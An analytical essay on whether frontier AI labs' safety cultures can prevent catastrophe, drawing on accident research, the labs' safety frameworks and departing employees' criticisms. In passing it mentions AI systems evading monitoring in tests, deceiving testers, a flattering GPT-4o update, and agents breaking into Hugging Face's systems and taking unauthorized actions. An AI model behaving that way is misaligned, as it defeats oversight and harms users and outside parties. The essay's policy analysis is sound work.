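# Whether frontier AI labs' safety cultures can avert catastrophic failures

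## What a safety culture is and why one may be hard to build in AI

A safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that determine what an organisation does when safety conflicts with speed, cost or ambition. The idea comes from hazardous industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and it became widely used after the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986. More recently, people have applied it to frontier AI labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies say that their rules and priorities will keep their models from causing a catastrophic failure, meaning irreparable harm on a very large scale through misuse or loss of human control. Critics, many of them former employees, doubt this. Some think the labs' safety cultures are weak. Others make a separate claim, which needs its own evidence,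 that even a good safety culture would not be enough under commercial competition.

Safety culture has no single agreed definition. In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), the psychologist James Reason borrowed one that ends with "the way we do things around here", and distinguished what an organisation is (its members' beliefs and attitudes) from what it has (its procedures, controls and policies). Outsiders can read a lab's policies, but it is harder to see whether staff believe in them, and those beliefs are also harder to change than the policies.

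Chernobyl was Reason's main example. The managers there agreed to an experiment, meant to improve safety, that would test whether a turbine still spinning after a power cut could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Other plants had refused to run it because it meant bypassing the reactor's safety systems. One of Chernobyl's managers told the chief accident investigator that a nuclear plant was only a big samovar. On the night of the test, an operator's error dropped the reactor to a dangerously low power level. The crew, who had recently won an award for delivering the most electricity, continued anyway and disabled one safety system after another in the half hour before the explosions. Reason judged that they had never learned to be afraid. They had had little chance to, because the Soviet nuclear industry had kept its mishaps secret for 35 years, even from its own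 engineers.

Reason used his "Swiss cheese" model to explain why culture can be to blame for an accident in which many particular things went wrong. A nuclear plant has many layers of defence, and every layer has holes in it, some from errors on the day and others from design or maintenance decisions whose effects can stay hidden for years. An accident happens only when the holes line up. Because the layers are so varied and spread out, very few things can weaken all of them at once, and culture is the most likely to do so. Reason conceded that even an excellent organisation misses some holes, but it differs from others in how it deals with the ones it knows about. Before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in Singapore. The group treasurer later admitted there was no excuse for leaving the books unbalanced, "but there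 was always something else more pressing".

### Reason's four parts, in an AI lab

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) asked what a safety culture consists of and how managers could engineer one. In his answer, people report problems, the organisation does not punish them for honest mistakes, it adapts under pressure, and it learns. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), this answer has influenced how the US Federal Aviation Administration thinks about both the airlines and itself.

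Reporting matters most where accidents are rare, because near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) are then almost the only data. Two successful aviation schemes, at NASA and British Airways, protect the identity of people who report, keep the reports from anyone who could discipline them, and send useful feedback quickly. Suppose an engineer at an AI lab sees a model evade its monitoring during a test. Under an equivalent scheme, the engineer could report it in a few minutes to a team that does not answer to the head of the product launch, and would find out what came of the report.

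Reason rejected the fashionable "no blame" rule because a few acts are reckless. He illustrated where blame should fall with a case from a safety consultant named Marx, in which an aircraft technician misses a crack in a fuselage. If the technician had set up the work stand and bright lights, as the airline required, he was unlucky. He deserves blame if he just walked underneath with a torch to save effort. But if he used the torch because the stand was broken, there were no lights and the plane was about to leave, most of the responsibility falls on the airline. An AI lab would be in that airline's position if it gave its testers four days for work that needs three weeks, and they missed a dangerous capability.

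Adapting under pressure mostly means giving authority to whoever understands the problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what earlier disasters could teach AI developers, describes culture as a "permitting frame" that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one. The equivalent in a lab would be a night-shift engineer who can stop a training run without first getting a vice-president's approval, and without ending their career if it was a false alarm. Learning takes longer and involves new tests, a changed procedure and, ideally, a warning to rival labs whose models may fail in the same way.

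Safety culture is difficult to measure. When the Federal Aviation Administration's safety office surveyed its own staff in 2023, 37% responded, while comparable surveys at the US nuclear regulator had response rates of 70% or more. The National Academies committee warned that even a good survey captures only the surface of a culture at one moment. Favorable survey results from an AI lab would therefore be weak evidence of a strong safety culture.

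### Can careful people run a dangerous technology?

Even all four parts may not be enough for some technologies. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident in any system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling, however careful its operators are. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary that applies the theory to aviation, explains that a system has tight coupling when events in one part easily spread to remote ones. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. He wrote of the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".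 He concluded that some systems are too dangerous to exist, and repeated this conclusion in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011).

A group at Berkeley began from the opposite observation. In the mid-1980s, as Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by Karl Weick, started to study what they called high-reliability organisations: those that run a dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control. The philosopher Daniel Little, in *High reliability organizations* (2019), lists the conditions that these researchers thought reliability needs:

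- leaders who put the avoidance of serious failure first, and keep telling everyone so
- redundancy, so that one person or channel can fail without disaster
- authority for the people closest to a danger to act on it
- recruitment, training and continuous operation that keep people vigilant
- learning from accidents and near misses, and rehearsing failures that have not happened yet

Little also notes that a later, popular handbook by Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe gives much less prominence to two things that matter a lot in a company: a commitment to safety at the very top, where it has to compete with profit, and a powerful safety executive who is outside the production hierarchy.

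The sharpest objection came from the political scientist Scott Sagan in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Sagan found a disturbing series of near-catastrophes in the archives on American nuclear weapons, some of them during the Cuban missile crisis. The disciplined, well-funded military in charge of the weapons had seemed highly reliable, since it had handled them for decades without an accidental war. Sagan argued that organisations hide or misread near-catastrophes because people fear blame and are tempted to conclude that the system works when a backup catches a failure. Tamuz (2004), in *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, makes the related point that layers of redundancy can obscure danger signals.

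One can also read the same archives as a record of defences that held every time. Each side can fit most of the evidence to its view, which is a real weakness of the whole debate. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) thought the Berkeley findings were of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Perrow allowed culture a larger role than his reputation suggests. In his essay *Normal Accidents*, in The Montreal Review, he wrote that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, and that both were therefore preventable. If the two worst reactor disasters in history were ordinary failures of organisation, then the quality of an organisation matters a great deal, though it is not all that matters.

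### Manheim's argument about AI

David Manheim, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, applied this literature to AI in a 2023 preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*. He argues that culture has to come before rules. Audits help people who care about safety find what they missed, but people who don't care turn audits into box-ticking and find ways around regulation, as carmakers did when they cheated on emissions tests. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that a firm that sees its auditor as an opponent will hide a problem the auditor finds, or make the smallest fix that will pass. An airline or a nuclear operator acts on the finding, because a safety failure would also hurt its business.

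AI lacks most of what supports a safety culture in other fields. Safety cultures usually depend on agreement about the risks, which AI researchers don't have. They also depend on people being exposed to the risks they manage. A pilot who skips a checklist is on board the plane, whereas the worst AI risks are rare, lie in the future and fall mostly on other people. Finally, safety cultures depend on routines such as checklists and drills, but these rehearse hazards that people already understand, and it is hard to write a checklist for a capability that no model has yet.

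In Manheim's account, AI instead inherited a norm of openness from academia, along with little custom of asking what harm one's work might do, and "move fast and break things" from start-ups. Cultures are hard to change once established, and he thought the companies were not trying very hard. In his view, they put profit ahead of safety and did not hire people who cared about safety culture, without whom even well-meaning managers would fail.

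The contrast with AI makes other industries look a little better than they are. Reason observed that no organisation is only in the business of being safe. He cited figures from oil exploration, where very low-risk work returned 8% or less, moderate-risk work about 12%, and high-risk work up to 15%. Competition pushes oil companies to take risks too, but they have seen the catastrophes that can result, and few companies survive a catastrophic accident they caused.

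Manheim's preprint treats Three Mile Island as the prototype for how safety cultures begin, with an accident leading to public outrage and then reform. A commenter on his forum post, *Safety culture for AI is important*, objected that Chernobyl and Fukushima, both far worse, came afterwards. Manheim replied by pointing to an article on the rise and fall of nuclear safety culture after Three Mile Island. The objection is weaker for Chernobyl, because American reforms could hardly have taken hold in a Soviet industry that hid its own accidents from its engineers. A larger difficulty is that the nuclear industry was able to survive and study Three Mile Island, and AI developers have no guarantee that they could do the same after their first disaster.

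Manheim recommends looking for future risks before they arrive, red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), auditing, and winning a real commitment from industry leaders. He partly admits that this is circular, since audits work best where a safety culture already exists, but he argues that an audit can at least make a lack of safety common knowledge. Reason suggests another way out of the circle, which is that what people do under an organisation's controls can in time change what they believe. *Unsafe at any AUC*, however, warns against treating culture as an operating system that engineers can install. Reason's view is compatible with this warning if a lab's leaders keep the new routines going when they are inconvenient, but it is uncertain whether they would.

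### Which of the 2023 claims still hold

Some of these claims are now out of date. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. The leading labs now have lists of dangers, though this does not amount to agreement on how likely those dangers are. Safety routines also exist. Manheim and colleagues report that red-teaming before release has become more common, with notable exceptions. But the field has moved away from the academic norm of openness, and they complain that companies quietly train away failures as they find them, so nobody else learns from them. The claim about hiring was too broad, since the large labs employ teams of safety researchers. A narrower version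 still holds, because a team that studies safety does not by itself change how everyone else works.

AI companies have kept their start-up habits more than their early caution. Manheim and colleagues blame competition for the end of cautious practices such as the staged release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and note that companies have released new models well before the full documents describing them. In 2025 they still called the industry "complacent about safety". They also object that OpenAI's framework does not stop a high-risk system, because the company adds safeguards until it can argue that the risk has fallen below a threshold it set itself.

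Manheim has since worked more on audits than on any other remedy, but they have largely not been put into practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at whole AI systems, found that more than 66% were concepts or proposals and that over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns, as Manheim does, that audits could become box-ticking, and adds that standards usually take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. It proposes an institution that would accredit auditors and fine bad ones. Manheim and colleagues suggest a simpler test that an auditor could apply now, which is to check whether a lab has records of safety failures that its own staff caught. They expect a healthy lab to have such records and consider their absence a warning sign.

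### Three questions

Most of the disagreement about AI labs comes down to three questions.

1. Do written commitments hold when they become costly? Every hazardous business feels the pull that Reason described in oil exploration, and a safety framework that the company itself wrote is one that the company can rewrite.

2. Does bad news reach someone who can stop the work? At Barings it reached London and nothing happened. Little regards a firm whose middle managers learn not to pass on their worries as already in a "pre-catastrophe situation".

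3. Can a company learn by trial and error when one error might be irreversible? Tamuz, citing La Porte, says that where accidents cost too much, organisations lose this usual way of learning. They then have to learn from near misses, which are the events that Sagan found organisations hiding or misreading.

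## The companies' case for their own safety practices

The companies argue that many organisations can build powerful AI, so a careful developer that stayed out of the field would leave it to less careful ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the level of danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they understand what happens inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

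A company also has to be near the frontier to learn what goes wrong there. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers learn more from time spent studying them.

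Amodei also hopes that good practices will spread between companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy published safety methods, and they want to copy whatever attracts recruits. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

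Anthropic's best example is its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was the first of its kind in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that now have one, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field. It is harder to say whether the good example outweighs that acceleration. Nobody can check his claim that the world faces less risk than it would if Anthropic did not exist.

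### How a safety framework works

A safety framework consists mainly of rules under which the company applies stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a threshold of dangerous capability. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for ordinary chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

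Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the protections, called ASL-3, that a model needs once it reaches this threshold. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers and block dangerous content. Only trusted users can get an exemption. Outsiders earn rewards for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy.

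Testing was the hard part. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had come to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not prove that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

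Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. This is probably the best evidence that its Responsible Scaling Policy changed what the company did, since staff built better classifiers to comply with it. But by Anthropic's account the burden of complying was reasonable, so the episode is little evidence of what happens when the burden is heavy.

### The promise to pause

The RSP originally contained a much more demanding promise, that Anthropic would pause training and release if the required safeguards were not ready in time. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

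In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses along with version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have understated the danger. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most.

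Manheim and colleagues would want an auditor to look for this kind of record, because the company caught the failures itself. The remedies are less reassuring. Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with a looser requirement. Both changes had sensible technical reasons, but they also made the rules easier to comply with. Similarly, in the same month that the ASL-3 safeguards came into force, Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

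On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the pause commitment. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Existing protections stayed in place. More demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, became recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. In return, it promised three kinds of openness:

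- Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its own staff use
- a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, on which it grades itself but which it does not treat as firm commitments
- outside review of the Risk Reports in certain circumstances

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It had hoped that governments would act as models crossed the thresholds, but the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness instead. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged the strictest of RAND's own security standards "currently not possible". Anthropic rejected the option of keeping the old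 structure and defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, because it considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Williams and Freund report another justification, that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger huge costs or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The admission is awkward for the company, which makes it more believable, but it also counts against relying on any framework in which a company judges its own models.

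### Was the promise ever binding?

Critics object that people at Anthropic had encouraged others to treat the RSP as a real commitment to stop. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, published a post in October 2023 titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. The company's defenders can point to an escape clause, which in the first version applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

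The escape clause was in a footnote, and the sentence that described the policy to the public did not include it. The critics are right about what readers were led to believe. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

Even so, after a negative first reaction, they came to view version 3.0 fairly favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last option. They also think the Risk Reports are a real gain, because no other frontier lab had explained in such a structured way why it went ahead with a model, released or not.

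They were also less worried than others because they had never thought a pause likely. If they were right, the old promise had protected the public less than it appeared to. It still had some value, since breaking it would have caused a scandal, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies going ahead probably will not. Williams and Freund wanted Anthropic to replace the promise with firmer ones that would burden it little, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. They also feared a reversal of the race to the top, in which other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

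Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects much of the board, and version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, of 8 July, reduced the number of staff who see the complete Risk Reports. Previously all employees with regular clearance could read them, but now the company has to show them to at least 200.

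### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Trust, but need explicit approval from them only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The Trust can also demand an external review, and it approves the reviewers.

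The Trust's greater power is over the board. The pseudonymous author loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported that before the company's stock-market listing the Trust elected four of the seven directors, with one of those seats vacant. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, found in the listing documents that the seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the general votes, while the Trust would still elect most of the board. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who read the same documents closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, the Trust can restrain the founders only as long as employees don't join them in overruling it.

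Anthropic employees who suspect a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) can raise it, anonymously if they wish, with the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to that officer. The company promises to investigate, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to stop people from raising safety concerns. In early 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

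The scheme has much in common with the aviation schemes that Reason admired. One difference is that the officer who receives reports also approves releases and interprets the policy, so an employee could be complaining to the person who made the decision. For that reason, reports also go to a second recipient, and the recipients must include a board member when the complaint is about the officer.

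### A threshold reached under the new rules

Anthropic also has a threshold for automated AI research, and in November 2026 it announced that its models had reached this threshold. The threshold is met if either the models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. A doubled pace means two years of progress in one. Because progress multiplies, if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in the effective scale of training, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

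In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

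On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Under the current RSP, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must also test its models' alignment systematically, improve its own search for jailbreaks, and publish Risk Reports on all this work with external review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its jailbreak-finding goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 target.

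None of these duties includes a pause. The old policy would have required one if adequate safeguards were not ready, unless Anthropic had used the escape clause. The company removed that obligation less than nine months before it reached the threshold. Although it had been open about wanting to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, this is still a clear case of a company dropping a written commitment before it became burdensome.

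In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development, but only under narrow conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable, it will hold back development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition may never be met. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety if all of them have strong protections.

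### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and can recommend against a release, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendation. The board can reverse the leadership's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release.

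OpenAI also defends iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems step by step and correcting the problems that appear in use. In April 2025, for instance, it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the update had made the model too flattering. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it then imagined that very powerful AI would arrive in a single leap. It now expects a series of smaller steps, and expects to learn something from each one about the next.

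This is the most direct answer any lab has given to the worry about learning by trial and error. It works well for visible, reversible failures like the flattery. It protects less against a model that does serious harm inside the company before release, or one whose first serious failure is irreversible.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets "Critical Capability Levels", and staff look for early warnings that a model is approaching one. Before general release, they must write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so Google's management can overrule DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

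Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adherence to its rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's broader escape clause dates from October 2024. None of the three companies now promises unconditionally to stop.

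### Delays and what they cost

The companies have nevertheless held models back. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected partners, which meant giving up sales to everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking steps such as releasing models to partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping.

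Anthropic had gone further by 30 November 2026. It had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if the safety work was not ready. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

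*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The delay counts against Mowshowitz's conclusion, a month earlier, that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

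The other, smaller measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own over time. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

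For any longer pause, the companies want others to stop too. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. In June, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). It warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". By November, Amodei was calling a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

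Supporting a pause on such terms requires nothing of a company until someone meets them. The statements would be more persuasive if the companies also paid for ways to verify a pause, or agreed in advance what evidence they would accept from a rival.

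## The case made by employees who left or spoke out

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who left the same week. Saunders, a former member, describes the team's goal as preparing for OpenAI to succeed in building AI that could do most things a human can, and then something smarter. Staff would then have to control a system smarter than they were, and nobody knew how.

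OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, notes that this was a serious commitment for a company whose main expense is computing. The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Even so, Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", and Fortune soon reported, citing people who knew the team, that it never came close to getting its share. The claim that the team was short of compute is more useful evidence than the line about shiny products, because OpenAI could have refuted it by publishing how much the team received.

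The company's leaders answered in general terms. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer post, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described past safety work and promised careful testing, but did not address the missing computing power. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team and folded it into its other research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month to do similar work, so he objected to how OpenAI was building advanced AI but was willing to help a rival build it.

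Salib, a law professor, thought such departures were themselves cause for alarm, because OpenAI had the best models to study and a safety researcher who left was giving up perhaps the best chance to work on the problem. The argument fits Leike better than Sutskever, who had at first backed the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 and may have left because he lost a power struggle. In his farewell message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated its long-term safety researchers. Fortune named eight others who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, who had said publicly that a lack of support for safety research was not his reason for leaving.

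### The exit agreements and the right to warn

Friendly farewells were weak evidence too, because OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that they were forbidden to mention. The news site Vox revealed the agreement in May 2024. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. OpenAI then promised not to take anyone's vested equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. In July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

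Kokotajlo helped to organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They argued that the companies know far more than anyone else about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work, but have little duty to tell governments. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements silence them. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much, because it mainly protects people who report something illegal, and most of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

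The signatories asked the companies for four things:

1. Do not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding earned equity. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely accepted this.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline and Anthropic has its reporting scheme, but an internal channel is only part of what the letter asked for.
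3. Let staff raise such concerns in public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets. Practice has moved a long way here, and by 2026 senior employees were doing this under their own names.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This request would cost the companies the most control, and they have conceded the least on it.

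California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned part of this into law. It forbids frontier developers from gagging or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a researcher who trains models and notices a danger would probably not qualify. It also does not cover anyone who goes to the press.

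The company still decides what counts as a leak when employees disclose information outside these channels. In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another Superalignment researcher, for leaking. It also dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). These may have been ordinary breaches of confidence, but neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak out can tell.

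Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the whistleblowers gave few specifics and said little about what safe development would look like. It found only one concrete complaint in Kokotajlo's interview with the New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The objection was fair, although the agreements the signatories were complaining about gave them an excuse. The one concrete complaint also held up better than it first seemed to, because Microsoft later acknowledged that it had tried out an early GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed the test.

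### Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson, who led the work on the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that iterative deployment is trial and error. Because OpenAI improves its guardrails in response to problems, he said, the method "guarantees periodic failures", and these failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. His main example was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

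OpenAI expects to learn from each small step, and Robinson in effect replies that it is learning too late. The comparison with aviation is awkward for him because aviation also learned from its crashes. An AI company, however, might not get the chance to learn from a disaster.

Robinson wants AI companies to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. Perrow would have doubted that this is always possible, but the Berkeley researchers would have recognised the idea. In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson never met a colleague who had experience keeping planes, reactors or the financial system safe. He may have missed someone in a large company, but OpenAI could easily say so if it employs such people. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI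 safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). He is only partly right, because a reactor engineer knows how to run a near-miss scheme and give an operator the authority to shut down a plant, but has no experience of working out whether a model is deceiving its testers.

He did not blame his colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working. They seldom considered big changes, let alone made them, because they were rushing from one launch to the next. He concluded that much of the solution has to be stronger incentives for safety from outside the company. This claim goes further than his complaint about hiring, because it implies that OpenAI would struggle to repair its culture even if many of its staff wanted to.

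OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Bot Mutiny also quotes OpenAI's promises to tighten security in test environments, work more with outside evaluators and improve live monitoring. Constantin reports that in the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. Giving up a launch is expensive, and it counts against the view that OpenAI never slows down. But the reply did not address Robinson's point about whom OpenAI hires.

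### Coxon's two charges

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no rival to be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

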